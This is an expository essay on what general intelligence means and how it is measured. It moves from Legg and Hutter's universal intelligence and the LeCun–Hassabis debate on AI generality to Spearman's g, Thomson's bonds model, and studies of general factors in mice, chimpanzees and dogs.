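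A high score across all environments also doesn't guarantee competence in ours. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2014) says that nobody would want to ride in a car driven by AIXI, because it would start with no knowledge of roads. Google's self-driving system started with a great deal, though it would do worse than AIXI in environments unrelated to driving.

The scale would have another problem even if someone could calculate it. The length of the shortest program depends on the reference machine, the idealised computer that runs the program. Changing the machine changes every length by at most a fixed number of bits. This matters little when predicting a sequence, because a predictor with an unsuitable machine makes only a limited number of extra mistakes. In Legg and Hutter's measure, however, a difference of 20 bits changes an environment's weight by a factor of about a million,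 and an agent that acts may never recover from one mistake.

Leike and Hutter use a simple environment to show how much the choice of reference machine can affect agents' scores. The agent's first action is either left, which leads to "heaven", with full reward forever, or right, which leads to "hell", with no reward forever. One reference machine gives this environment 99.9 per cent of the total weight, so every agent that goes left scores above 0.999 and every agent that goes right scores below 0.001. Another machine gives the same weight to an environment with heaven and hell swapped, which reverses the ranking of the same agents.

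The same method works against AIXI. Any version of AIXI scores near zero under some choice of machine, while other agents score almost 1 under the same choice. Any program, even one that does nothing, scores almost the maximum under some choice of machine. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective".

Allowing only "natural" machines might exclude obviously rigged ones like these, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural machine. In 2010 Markus Müller tried weighting machines by how easily they simulate one another, but found that the weights never settle on fixed values. Another proposal is to allow only machines for which a short program can translate to and from some standard machine, but someone still has to choose the standard machine.

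Leike and Hutter also prove that, across all computable environments, no agent can do at least as well as another everywhere and better somewhere. If two agents behave differently, their actions diverge at some point. Some environment rewards the first agent forever for its action at that point and punishes any other action, and another environment does the same for the second agent's action. In the ten kitchens, the robot that could do everything ranked at least as high as the coffee robot whatever the weights. But the full set of computable environments includes some that punish the more capable robot for acting differently from the coffee robot. Even comparisons of generality that don't depend on the weights therefore need a restricted list of tasks.

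### LeCun and Hassabis

In December 2025 two prominent AI researchers argued in public about whether people are general. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner then at Meta, said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence, because the term really refers to human-level intelligence, which is highly specialised. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* quotes him as saying, "We think of ourselves as being general, but it's simply an illusion." His example was chess, which people play badly because they lack the speed and memory to explore enough sequences of moves. He had made a similar point in an earlier talk in Paris, calling AGI a misnomer, as quoted in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*.

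Demis Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis called brains "extremely general", but he accepted that any finite system must specialise to some degree in the kinds of problem it learns from. He argued that the architecture of a general system can in principle learn anything computable "in the Turing Machine sense", given enough time, memory and data, and that human brains and large AI models are approximate Turing machines. A Turing machine is an abstract computer with unlimited memory that can run any program.

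Hassabis is right that the two ideas differ. Universal intelligence is a score over all computable environments, and an agent could be very broad without scoring well on it. But his own definition is too strong if it means learning from examples alone. For any program that predicts the next digit in a sequence of 0s and 1s, a second program can run the first and always output the digit it did not predict. The resulting sequence is computable, and the first program gets every digit wrong, however much time, memory and data it has. Gordon Belot has proved a range of such results. Sterkenburg and Grünwald report his proof that every computable predictor has an "evil twin" that succeeds only where the predictor doesn't. If brains are approximate Turing machines, as Hassabis says, they have the same limitation.

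He may have meant only that a general system could carry out any computable procedure if someone taught it the steps. A patient person with a pencil and unlimited paper can do that, and so can a 1980s home computer with enough extra memory, although nobody would call the computer generally intelligent. The person differs from the computer in how much they can learn without being given the program, and Turing machines don't help to measure that.

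Hassabis's remarks about history are better evidence. He found it amazing that people invented chess, science and the Boeing 747 with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. These achievements vary widely, and evolution can't have prepared anyone specifically for most of them. But they are the work of many people over many generations, and no single person could design and build a 747, so they show more about what humans can do together than about the breadth of one brain.

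### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

LeCun and three co-authors set out his side more fully in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, February 2026). The paper classifies definitions of AGI along two axes. One axis distinguishes being able to *learn* tasks from being able to *do* them without further learning, which is close to the difference between adaptability and existing competence. The other axis is scope, which can be anything, anything important, anything humans can do, or anything important that humans can do.

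They then reject most existing definitions. They argue that a definition covering everything computable is not feasible, and that one limited to what humans do isn't really about generality. Definitions based on doing tasks are hard to assess, because testers would have to keep adding tasks forever. They place Legg and Hutter's definition in this task-based group and call it infeasible. That classification seems doubtful, since an agent in Legg and Hutter's framework starts without knowing which environment it is in and has to learn as it goes.

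Their argument about feasibility rests on the no-free-lunch theorem and on the claim that a system that spreads finite energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none left for each. But a system needn't spread its energy evenly. Legg and Hutter's weights shrink so fast that a limited number of environments account for nearly the whole score. Energy spent on one task can also help with another when the two have something in common. For example, someone who learns to read for one purpose can read for others.

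Goldfeder and colleagues first argue that Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the greatest human chess player ever, isn't objectively good at chess. Ordinary computers now play far better, so he only looks good next to other people. That is a fair point about his capability, but it doesn't show that he lacks generality. He learned chess, and he also speaks, cooks and finds his way around cities. Stronger chess programs wouldn't change the range of things he can do.

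Chess does affect a measure of breadth if the pass mark is high enough. If passing a task means matching the best machine, people fail at chess, Go, long multiplication and many other tasks, so they look narrow, although the chess engine still passes only one task.

Goldfeder and colleagues have better examples in tasks that people can barely do, such as echolocation, which many animals do far better. Another example would be recognising faces in photographs whose pixels are all rearranged by the same scheme. People couldn't do it, even though the photographs still contain all their information and a computer could easily restore them. People may well overlook such gaps in their breadth when they judge how general they are.

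In answer to Hassabis, they also argue that even if brains are approximately Turing machines, real people have finite time, memory and attention, and can represent only an infinitesimal fraction of possible functions. This is true of every finite system. Ten yes/no questions have 1,024 possible combinations of answers, and the number of ways to label those combinations "yes" or "no" has 309 digits. A machine that used 1,000 bits of memory to store its rule could represent at most one in 17 million of these labellings. Almost all the labellings it couldn't represent are random lists that nobody would ever need. People, rats and chess engines would each represent a vanishingly small share of all functions, so the size of that share can't show which of them is more general.

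Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing AGI with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence" (SAI). An SAI could adapt to outperform humans at any task they can do, and to do useful tasks they can't. They would measure it by how fast it acquires new skills. By May 2026, LeCun was emphasising a stricter standard, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"*. He suggested that real intelligence appears when someone solves a new problem without any prior training.

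The SAI proposal replaces competence with adaptability, but it still needs a notion of breadth. Its definition covers "any task humans can do", which is already demanding, and also requires adapting to useful tasks outside the human range. Goldfeder and colleagues leave "utility" undefined and call its exact meaning largely irrelevant to their argument, but that meaning determines how much an SAI has to be able to learn. The requirement to go beyond the human range would be easy to satisfy if only five such tasks were useful, but might be impossible if there were millions.

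A system's measured speed of learning also depends on which tasks are tested. Suppose one system masters any new board game in a minute but can't learn anything else, while another takes a day to learn any task, from board games to bookkeeping. A test of only board games would rank the first system higher. To credit the second system for its breadth, someone has to add bookkeeping to the test and decide how to count a failure to learn when averaging speeds. These are the same choices about which tasks to include and how to weight them that Goldfeder and colleagues hoped to avoid by giving up generality.

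Their slogan is that the AI that folds proteins shouldn't be the AI that folds laundry. But an SAI would have to be able to adapt to both tasks, since humans can fold laundry and predicting the shapes of proteins is useful. Both can be true if one adaptable system, or a collection of them, produces a separate specialist for each job. Whatever produces the specialists would then be broad even though each specialist is narrow, much as the method behind AlphaGo was broader than the Go player it produced.

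### What theory leaves open

Theory alone can rule out a machine that learns every computable pattern from examples, or one that has the highest universal intelligence on every reference machine. LeCun and Hassabis both accept that finite systems specialise, but they disagree about whether human abilities are broad enough to be called "general", and theory sets no threshold for that.

Theory also doesn't determine how much performance a system loses by becoming broader. Goldfeder and colleagues expect specialised systems to outperform broader ones. They cite AlphaFold and cases where training a network on several tasks makes it worse at some of them, though they admit that such training can help when the tasks share structure. Goldblum and colleagues point to the history of machine learning, in which engineers replaced separate specialised methods for images, language and other data with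 the same kind of network. The no-free-lunch theorem is consistent with both views, because it doesn't specify which problems a system will face or how much they have in common. Researchers have to measure how much breadth a system achieves with limited resources. For example, they could train two models of the same size for the same time, one on proteins alone and the other on proteins and laundry tasks, and compare how well they predict proteins.

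## Correlations between mental tests in people

People's scores on different mental tests tend to correlate positively. This pattern, called the positive manifold, is among the best-replicated results in psychology, but psychologists still dispute its cause. Some attribute it to a single ability that people have in different amounts and use for every kind of mental work. Others have worked out how the same correlations could arise without such an ability.

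### Spearman's schoolchildren

The dispute goes back to *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured* (1904), in which the English psychologist Charles Spearman asked whether simple laboratory tests were related to intelligence in ordinary life. He tested 123 people: 60 children at a village school in Berkshire, 37 boys at a preparatory school that mainly trained its pupils for Harrow, and 26 adults.

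Spearman's laboratory tests measured the senses. A child heard two notes and chose the higher, looked at two grey cards and chose the darker, or lifted two weights and chose the heavier. Spearman looked for the smallest difference at which the child got about eight answers in ten right. He used school examinations and teachers' impressions as measures of intelligence. In the village, he also asked the two oldest children to rank their classmates for common sense.

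His best-known correlations come from the preparatory school. "English" there covers all lessons taught in English, including history and geography, and the pitch figures are based on just 22 boys, all of whom took music lessons.

| | Classics | French | English | Maths | Pitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.83 | | | | |
| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | | | |
| Maths | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | | |
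| Pitch | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.45 | |
| Music | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 |

All fifteen correlations are positive. They shrink or stay the same down each column and from left to right along each row, except that maths correlates slightly more with music than with pitch. Spearman called this pattern a hierarchy. One would expect it if all the subjects depended on a single common ability, classics most and music least, and had nothing else in common.

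He then allowed for measurement error, because an imprecise test correlates weakly with everything, including a repeat of itself. In the village, measures of intelligence correlated with measures of the senses at 0.38 on average. The intelligence measures correlated with one another at 0.55, and the sense measures with one another at 0.25. Spearman treated the disagreement within each set as error and calculated 0.38 / √(0.55 × 0.25), which is about 1. He concluded that whatever the intelligence measures had in common was the same thing that the sense measures had in common.

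To check the formula, he had a man and a woman shoot at the same series of numbered bands on a target. Their hits correlated at 0.52, because neither was a perfect shot. The correction raised this to the expected value of 1.

Spearman inferred that all intellectual activities share "one fundamental function (or group of functions)", and that each also has its own specific element. The words in brackets are compatible with the views of most of his later critics. He also found that closely related subjects could have more in common with each other than the general function could explain, as two Latin papers did, and two French ones.

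The result from the village is fragile. *Spearman's School data*, an unsigned web page that re-enters his figures, follows the psychologist Raymond Fancher in correcting a mistake. Spearman had ranked two children sixth for cleverness and nobody sixteenth. In the recalculated table, the correlation between pitch and light is −0.02, and Spearman's formula still gives a value close to 1. But if that correlation had happened to be 0.2, the formula would have given about 0.9, and at −0.2 it would have given about 1.2. Chance differences of that size are common with 24 children.

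### A general factor by hand

Suppose a large group of people takes four tests, and every pair of tests correlates at 0.5. The variance of a set of scores is their average squared distance from the mean. If we rescale each test's scores to have a variance of 1, the four tests have a total variance of 4. The correlations between the tests form this table.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
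| A | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| D | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Factor analysis is a family of methods for reducing many correlated scores to a few underlying dimensions. Principal components analysis, a closely related method, finds the weighted total of the tests that varies most across people, with weights whose squares add up to 1. The four tests here are interchangeable, so the best weights are all 1/2.

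The variance of A + B + C + D is the sum of every entry in the table, four 1s and twelve 0.5s, which is 10. Multiplying each score by 1/2 divides the variance by 4, which leaves 2.5. This is the first eigenvalue, the variance along the first dimension, and it is 62.5 per cent of the total variance of 4. The other three dimensions are contrasts between tests, such as A minus B, and each has an eigenvalue of 0.5.

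Spearman's own model gives a lower percentage. It treats each score as the sum of a general part, shared by all four tests, and a part specific to that test. The general part must have a variance of 0.5 to produce correlations of 0.5, so g accounts for 50 per cent of the differences on each test. The other 12.5 points come from the specific parts, which don't fully cancel out across only four tests. Published percentages therefore depend somewhat on the method.

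When all the correlations in a table are positive, a pattern called a positive manifold, the first dimension gives every test a positive weight. Such a table therefore always yields a general factor, whatever produced the correlations.

### Thomson's bonds

According to *A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence* (Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn, 2009), the educational psychologist Godfrey Thomson realised by 1914 that the correlations between mental tests could be explained without a general ability. He supposed instead that the mind contains a great many small, independent abilities, which he called bonds.

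Suppose there are 1,000 independent bonds and each test draws on a random 500 of them. A person's score is the sum of their levels on those 500. Any two tests share about 250 bonds, and only the shared bonds make the scores correlate. The expected correlation is 250/500, or 0.5. Four such tests produce the table above, with the same first eigenvalue of 2.5. A bond has a one in sixteen chance of contributing to all four tests, and with twenty tests the chance is less than one in a million. The scores can therefore show a strong general factor even though nobody in the population has a general ability.

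Thomson's model reproduces Spearman's hierarchy too. If two tests draw on fractions p and q of the bonds, their expected correlation is √(p × q). Tests that draw on 81, 64, 49 and 36 per cent of the bonds would correlate like this:

| | A (81%) | B (64%) | C (49%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| B (64%) | 0.72 | | |
| C (49%) | 0.63 | 0.56 | |
| D (36%) | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.42 |

Spearman later devised a check for a single common ability. If such an ability exists, the correlation of A with B times that of C with D should equal the correlation of A with C times that of B with D. Here both products are 0.3024, so Thomson's bonds pass the check. Raymond Cattell, a former pupil of Spearman's, recalled feeling "something near panic" when he saw that random factors could account for the results. Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of g's*, quotes the remark but thinks the panic was unnecessary. He argues that Thomson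 put g in at the start, because a bond that can contribute to any test is already a small piece of general ability. On his view, the fraction of bonds that a test draws on is another way of expressing its g-loading (its correlation with g). Tredoux adds that Thomson never explained how a mind would divide a problem among its bonds and combine their results.

He is right that the formulas are equivalent. *Measuring mental capacity* (Bartholomew, Allerhand and Deary, 2013) also finds the two models statistically indistinguishable, but treats them as radically different accounts of how the brain works. One model has an ability that contributes to every test, while the other has a pool of elements, almost none of which contributes to every test. Evidence other than the test correlations might distinguish them.

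Some of that evidence is hard to explain with Thomson's theory. Tests that look alike should share many bonds and so correlate strongly, but repeating digits forwards correlates only modestly with repeating them backwards, while vocabulary correlates strongly with abstract pattern puzzles. Brain damage often impairs one ability and spares others, whereas losing bonds at random should lower every score a little. This pattern is also hard to explain with Spearman's theory, unless the damage misses whatever his general ability depends on.

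### What later studies found

In modern test batteries, g usually accounts for 40 to 50 per cent of the differences between people. For example, a sample of Scots took the eleven parts of a Wechsler test, a widely used IQ test. Every correlation between the parts was positive, from 0.14 between repeating digits and assembling objects to 0.72 between vocabulary and general knowledge. The g-loadings ran from 0.48 to 0.83, and their squares averaged about 48 per cent, so roughly half of the differences on a typical test are unrelated to g.

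Some of the remaining differences are common to groups of similar tests. John Carroll reanalysed more than 460 data sets in *Human Cognitive Abilities* (1993) and arranged the results in three levels. Dozens of narrow abilities, such as spelling or judging lengths, are at the bottom. Eight broad abilities, including memory, visual perception and processing speed, are in the middle. The broad abilities also correlate with one another, so g is at the top. *Introduction to the Special Section on Cognitive Abilities* (2004) describes a wide consensus that abilities form a hierarchy with g at its top, and reports that the specific abilities improve long-term predictions about people's lives.

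Cattell and his student John Horn accepted the broad abilities but rejected the top level. Two of their broad abilities are fluid intelligence, which people use to solve unfamiliar problems, and crystallised intelligence, which consists of acquired knowledge and skills. These correlate strongly across people, but fluid intelligence tends to peak at around 20 and then decline slowly, while crystallised intelligence holds steady or grows through adulthood.

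Horn and Cattell also argued that different batteries would produce different general factors. Arthur Jensen (1986), in *g: Artifact or Reality?*, argued that the factors correlate highly as long as the tests in each battery are numerous and varied, and later evidence supports him. In *Just One g* (2004), Wendy Johnson and colleagues studied 436 adults who had taken three batteries, and found that the three general factors correlated at 0.99, 0.99 and 1.00. Johnson and two colleagues repeated the analysis in 2008 with five batteries and 500 Dutch seamen, and nearly all the correlations were at least 0.95. The exceptions, one as low as 0.77, involved a battery of four similar puzzles.

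This rules out the idea that g is an accident of which tests a psychologist picked, at least among tests of the usual kinds. It doesn't help decide between Spearman and Thomson. If two batteries each contain ten tests, and all twenty tests correlate at 0.5, the total scores on the two batteries will correlate at 10/11, or 0.91, under either model. Johnson and colleagues' figures are higher because their method removes the specific parts of the tests, and both models then predict a correlation of 1. Thomson's model predicts such high correlations because two large random samples from the same pool of bonds will resemble each other.

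g also predicts how people do at school. Ian Deary and colleagues followed more than 70,000 English children in *Intelligence and Educational Achievement* (2007). A general factor from ability tests at age 11 correlated at 0.81 with a general factor from public examinations at 16. Influence also runs the other way. Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob, in *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?* (2018), estimate that each extra year of schooling adds one to five IQ points.

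How well general mental ability predicts job performance is disputed. In *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology* (1998), Frank Schmidt and John Hunter put the correlation at 0.51. The raw correlations were much lower, partly because employers can measure performance only in the people they hire, who are often more alike in ability than the applicants were. Schmidt and Hunter adjusted the figure upwards to allow for this. In *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (2022), Paul Sackett and colleagues argued that such adjustments had generally been too large, and arrived at 0.31. The share of differences in performance that ability scores account for is the square of the correlation, so the lower estimate reduces it from about 26 per cent to about 10. Other specialists have defended the larger adjustments.

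### Jensen's case for g

Jensen gave his fullest defence of g in *The g Factor* (1998). He regarded g as a source of differences between people that had its basis in biology, probably in the speed or efficiency with which the brain processes information. He didn't consider it a skill or a body of knowledge, since tests with very different contents can have similar g-loadings. He called g highly heritable in his *Precis of The g Factor* (1999) and listed its biological correlates, including brain size, the brain's electrical responses to stimuli, the speed at which nerves conduct signals, and the rate at which the brain uses glucose during mental work.

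Jensen preferred the symbol g to the word "intelligence" because psychologists had never agreed on what the word meant, whereas anyone can calculate g from a table of correlations by a stated procedure. He thought that if "intelligence" had a scientific use, it was for the mental processes that all normal members of a species share, such as perception, learning and memory. He reserved g for differences among those members. So even on his terms, g doesn't explain why people are more versatile than rats.

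The biological findings make it hard to dismiss g as a product of the tests alone, but they don't show that it is one thing. Faster nerves throughout the brain could improve many separate bonds. Heritability is the share of the differences in a population that genetic differences account for, and many genes could each affect different abilities. Some of the correlations are moderate. Tredoux gives about 0.4 for brain size among adults and uses this against Thomson, since a larger brain should hold more bonds. Jensen himself says that the neurobiological basis of g is still unexplained.

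Jensen also attributed differences in average test scores between racial groups at least partly to genes. Hunt (1999) addresses this claim, among others, in *The Modifiability of Intelligence*. Those claims made all of Jensen's work on g bitterly contested.

### Thurstone and Gould

Louis Thurstone, a psychologist at the University of Chicago, tried to do without g. In *Primary Mental Abilities* (1938) he analysed more than fifty tests taken by 240 people, most of them students. He came to favour seven separate abilities, including verbal comprehension, number, spatial ability and memory.

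He could describe the scores this way because factor analysis doesn't have a unique answer. Suppose two verbal tests correlate at 0.58, as do two spatial tests, and each verbal test correlates with each spatial test at 0.40. The table gives two descriptions of these correlations, each with two uncorrelated dimensions. The numbers in the table are loadings.

| Tests | General | Verbal versus spatial | Verbal ability | Spatial ability |
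|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two verbal tests | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.28 |
| Two spatial tests | 0.70 | −0.30 | 0.28 | 0.71 |

The correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings on each dimension, summed across the dimensions. With a general factor, a verbal and a spatial test correlate at 0.70 × 0.70 − 0.30 × 0.30, or 0.40. With two separate abilities, they correlate at 0.71 × 0.28 + 0.28 × 0.71, which is also 0.40. Statisticians call switching between these descriptions a rotation, and it doesn't change any of the correlations.

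With separate abilities, though, each spatial test has to draw partly on verbal ability, and each verbal test partly on spatial ability. If verbal tests use only verbal ability and spatial tests only spatial ability, the two abilities have to correlate at 0.40/0.58, or 0.69, which brings back a general factor one level up. Thurstone likewise later allowed his primary abilities to correlate, and other psychologists showed that a general factor could account for his original data equally well.

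The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould used Thurstone's rotations against g in *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981). He accused g's defenders of reification, which means treating a mathematical abstraction as a thing in the head. Jensen (1982) replied in a hostile review, predicting that specialists would think less of the book than the popular press had. The best answer to Gould is that the case for g has never rested on factor analysis alone, because g also predicts examination results and correlates with measurements of the brain. Those findings show that the scores reflect real differences between people, but they don't show that g is a single thing, because an average of many things can also make predictions. A country's price index, for example, predicts wage demands, but it is an average of many prices and not a single object that pushes up the price of bread.

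### Abilities that help or limit one another

Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed another explanation for the positive manifold in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (2006). In their theory, called mutualism, a child's abilities start out unrelated and help one another to grow. A child with a good memory learns more words, and a child who knows more words gets more out of an arithmetic lesson. The theory's equations come from ecology, where they describe species that benefit from one another's presence.

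In a simple version, each ability eventually reaches this level:

**x = K + c × (sum of the other abilities)**

Here x is the ability's final level, K is the level it would have reached without help, and c is the strength of the help. Suppose four abilities have K values that are uncorrelated across people and equally spread out. If c is 0, the final levels are uncorrelated too. If c is 0.16, so that each ability gains 0.16 of a point for every point in each of the other three, every pair of final levels correlates at 0.5, and the first eigenvalue is again 2.5. Two people with equally high scores may have quite different K values.

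Unlike the models of Spearman and Thomson, mutualism makes predictions about how abilities grow. Rogier Kievit and colleagues twice tested nearly 800 people aged 14 to 25 for *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning* (2017). People who started with higher scores in either ability improved more in the other. Mutualism would produce this pattern, but so might an unmeasured influence on both abilities.

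Training studies are less favourable to mutualism. With the numbers above, a lasting improvement in one ability should eventually raise each of the others by about a quarter as much. Training people's working memory, the capacity to hold and use information for a few seconds, usually improves performance on similar tasks but improves reasoning little or not at all. However, the training tends to last weeks, while mutualism is a theory about years of development. Critics also point out that scores on tests with higher g-loadings tend to be more heritable, which they consider hard to explain if g only emerges as abilities interact.

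Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway's *Process Overlap Theory* (2016) is closer to Thomson's account, and they acknowledge his influence. Like Thomson, they suppose that each test draws on many processes, but they don't think these are a random sample. Some processes, such as controlling attention and updating working memory, are involved in a very wide range of tests, while others are involved only in verbal tests or only in spatial ones. A general factor appears because different tests share the widely used processes. This would explain why tests of fluid reasoning, which rely heavily on attention and working memory, have some of the highest g-loadings.

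Kovacs and Conway add that strength in one kind of process can't make up for weakness in another. Suppose someone's attention is adequate for 40 per cent of the problems on a test, and their verbal skill is adequate for 90 per cent. If the two are independent and every problem needs both, the person will solve 0.4 × 0.9, or 36 per cent, of the problems. Perfect verbal skill would raise this only to 40 per cent. Their weak attention would also limit them on spatial and numerical tests.

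A defender of g could reply that the processes involved in nearly every test are themselves a general ability, since Spearman's phrase "or group of functions" would cover them. But if there are several such processes rather than one, two people with the same g can fail for different reasons, and no single improvement would help them both.

### Spearman's law of diminishing returns

Spearman's law of diminishing returns is the claim that mental tests correlate less strongly among more able people. In *The Abilities of Man* (1927), Spearman reported an average correlation of 0.78 among children whom schools then classed as mentally defective, and 0.47 among other children. Douglas Detterman and Mark Daniel revived interest in the claim in 1989, when they found correlations up to twice as high in low-IQ groups as in high-IQ groups. Diana Blum and Heinz Holling pooled about a century of studies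 in *Spearman's Law of Diminishing Returns* (2017) and found that the effect held overall.

One explanation, from process overlap theory, is that people with weak attention or working memory run into the same limit on many tests, so their scores on those tests are all low, while people without that limit differ mainly in their more specialised abilities.

The size of the effect is uncertain because the tests themselves can create it. If a vocabulary test is too easy for the most able people, most of them will score near the maximum, and the small differences between their scores will depend more on careless slips. Aja Murray and colleagues showed in *Spearman's Law of Diminishing Returns: A Statistical Artifact?* (2013) that lopsided distributions of scores can make the law appear to hold when it doesn't.

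Even if the law holds, it doesn't imply that able people are competent at fewer kinds of things. In a group of gifted students, the best mathematician may be only an average writer for that group, so maths and writing correlate weakly within it. That student may still write better than nearly everyone outside the group.

### What g leaves out

Spearman noticed in 1904 that correlations depend on who takes the tests. An earlier study at Columbia University had found almost no relation between laboratory tests and students' grades. Spearman attributed this mainly to hurried testing, but he also pointed out that university students are a selected group, and that correlations are smaller among people who are more alike.

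In Spearman's model of the four tests, half the variance on each test comes from g. Suppose a university admits only people who are fairly similar in general ability, so that the variance from g falls from 0.5 to 0.25 while the specific part stays at 0.5. The correlation between tests drops to 0.25/0.75, or 0.33, and the first eigenvalue drops to 2, which is 50 per cent of the total. If everyone admitted had the same general ability, the correlations would be 0, each of the four dimensions would account for 25 per cent of the variance, and there would be no g to find. Yet all these students would still have the ability and could use it on every test. The same reasoning applies to any general factor among animals or AI models.

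Even a large g doesn't mean that someone who improves at one thing will improve at another. According to James Flynn's *What Is Intelligence?* (2007), American children gained about 24 IQ points between 1947 and 2002 on a test of explaining how two things are alike, but only about 2 on arithmetic. Within any one generation, children who do well on one of these tests tend to do well on the other, but this correlation would not have helped anyone predict such different gains.

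IQ tests also deliberately leave out most of what people can do. Nearly all adults can follow a conversation, recognise their friends, find their way home, use an unfamiliar door and tell when a colleague is annoyed. A question that everyone answers correctly can't distinguish one person from another, so test-makers usually drop it or use it only as a warm-up.

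## General intelligence in other animals

Researchers study general intelligence in animals both within and between species. Within a species, they ask whether individuals that do well on one test also tend to do well on others. If so, the scores form a positive manifold, and researchers call its general factor g, as they do in people. Between species, they compare average scores to see whether some species do better than others on many kinds of tests. They usually call a general factor in those averages G.

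The two questions can have opposite answers. In the invented example below, animals from three species take two tests, and each pair of numbers is one animal's scores.

| | Species 1 | Species 2 | Species 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | (1, 3), (2, 2), (3, 1) | (4, 6), (5, 5), (6, 4) | (7, 9), (8, 8), (9, 7) |
| Case 2 | (1, 7), (2, 8), (3, 9) | (4, 4), (5, 5), (6, 6) | (7, 1), (8, 2), (9, 3) |

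In case 1, the species' averages on the two tests are 2 and 2, 5 and 5, and 8 and 8, which correlate at 1, so there is a perfect G. Within each species, though, the animal that is best at the first test is worst at the second, so there is no g. In case 2, the scores correlate at 1 within every species, but the species' averages (2 and 8, 5 and 5, 8 and 2) correlate at −1.

Hernández-Orallo (2018), in *I.G*, notes that G, like g, is a population measure.

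### Mice

Mice provide the best evidence for g outside our own species. In *Individual Differences in the Expression of a “General” Learning Ability in Mice*, Matzel, Han and colleagues (2003) tested 56 mice on five learning tasks: associating a signal with a shock, avoiding something unpleasant, getting through a maze, telling smells apart, and navigating in a pool of water. The tasks made different demands on the animals' senses and movements. According to *The causes of variation in learning and behavior*, the researchers chose a genetically varied strain, rather than the nearly identical mice most laboratories use, because they wanted large differences between individuals. Performance on all the tasks correlated positively, and a single factor accounted for 38 per cent of the differences.

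In a later study of 43 mice, Louis Matzel and other colleagues also took 21 measurements of traits that might explain why a mouse does well on everything, such as running speed, balance, grip strength and reactions to stress. Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2017), in *The evolution of general intelligence*, report that general activity, physical abilities and direct measures of fear did not explain g. Mice with higher g explored more, but drugs that reduce anxiety made mice explore more without learning any better. Burkart and colleagues suggest that curious mice may come across more chances to learn over their lives.

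In other experiments, mice that scored higher on the general factor, g, were better at working out what a new item meant by ruling out the familiar ones. Training mice's working memory also raised their g, although similar training in people usually does little for reasoning.

Some mouse studies have failed to find g. Charles Locurto and colleagues tested 60 mice in 2003, and their first factor accounted for only 19.4 per cent of the differences between the mice. Their analysis included measures of activity and stress alongside the cognitive tasks. In 2006 they ran two more experiments and found a general factor only after removing such measures. An earlier study of theirs had found a general factor, but the tests were mainly mazes and other spatial tasks, so the factor might have reflected a sense of direction.

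### Chimpanzees and dogs

Results for chimpanzees conflict. Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave 106 chimpanzees and 105 two-year-old children a battery of tasks about the physical world and about other individuals, such as keeping track of a hidden object, comparing quantities and following someone's gaze. *The Structure of Individual Differences in the Cognitive Abilities of Children and Chimpanzees* (2010) analysed 15 of the tasks and found that a single factor could not account for the scores of either species. The chimpanzees' scores required one factor for spatial tasks and another for a mixture of physical and social tasks, while the children's required separate spatial, physical and social factors.

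This counts against g in chimpanzees, but the same analysis failed to find g in children, and psychologists using other tests regularly find it in people. The method may therefore have missed it. Burkart and colleagues point out that scores on some tasks hardly varied, and that human intelligence tests rarely include social tasks. They also object to deciding in advance which tasks belong together, because nobody knows how a chimpanzee's abilities divide up.

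William Hopkins and colleagues gave 13 tasks from the same battery to 99 chimpanzees in 2014 and did find a general factor. They estimated its heritability at about 53 per cent, and the results held when they retested 86 of the animals two years later. The general factor appeared in the unrotated analysis but seemed to be missing after a rotation like the ones Thurstone used on human tests, so their conclusion depended partly on how they described the scores. *General Intelligence in Another Primate* (Banerjee, Chabris and colleagues, 2009) reported a general factor in cotton-top tamarins, a species of monkey, though from only 22 animals given 11 tasks.

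In one of the larger recent studies, *Age-related effects on a hierarchical structure of canine cognition* (2024), Bognár, Turcsán and colleagues tested 129 pet dogs on seven cognitive tasks. The final analysis excludes two tasks, following a pointing hand and paying attention to an object, because their scores were unreliable. Scores on three of the other tasks formed a problem-solving factor. These tasks involved getting treats out of a wobbling toy, reaching food in a box with one open side, and remembering where food was hidden. Scores on the last two tasks, in which dogs earned food by offering new behaviours or making eye contact, formed a learning factor.

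The two factors correlated at 0.47. Removing the effect of age reduced this only to 0.43, so the correlation does not seem to arise mainly from old dogs doing worse at everything. Bognár and colleagues concluded that a higher-level common factor underlies both, but with only two lower factors, this adds nothing to the finding that they correlate. Dogs that scored higher on the common factor also moved around more in an unfamiliar room and showed more interest in a new object. Bognár and colleagues treat these links as support for their factor, but livelier dogs might simply try harder at every task.

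### How strong is the animal g?

Poirier, Kozlovsky and colleagues (2020), in *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?*, combined 555 correlations between pairs of cognitive measures in animals and found an average of 0.185 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.087 to 0.287). They describe this as "relatively weak support" for general intelligence. Squaring 0.185 gives about 0.03, so animals' scores on one test typically account for about 3 per cent of the variation in scores on another.

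That figure is closer than it looks to the 30 to 40 per cent that a first factor typically accounts for in mice, because the first dimension's share depends on the number of tests as well as on how strongly they correlate. The table shows its share in a principal components analysis when every pair of tests has the same correlation.

| Correlation | Share with 5 tests | Share with 10 tests |
|---|---|---|
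| 0 | 20% | 10% |
| 0.185 | 35% | 27% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 55% |

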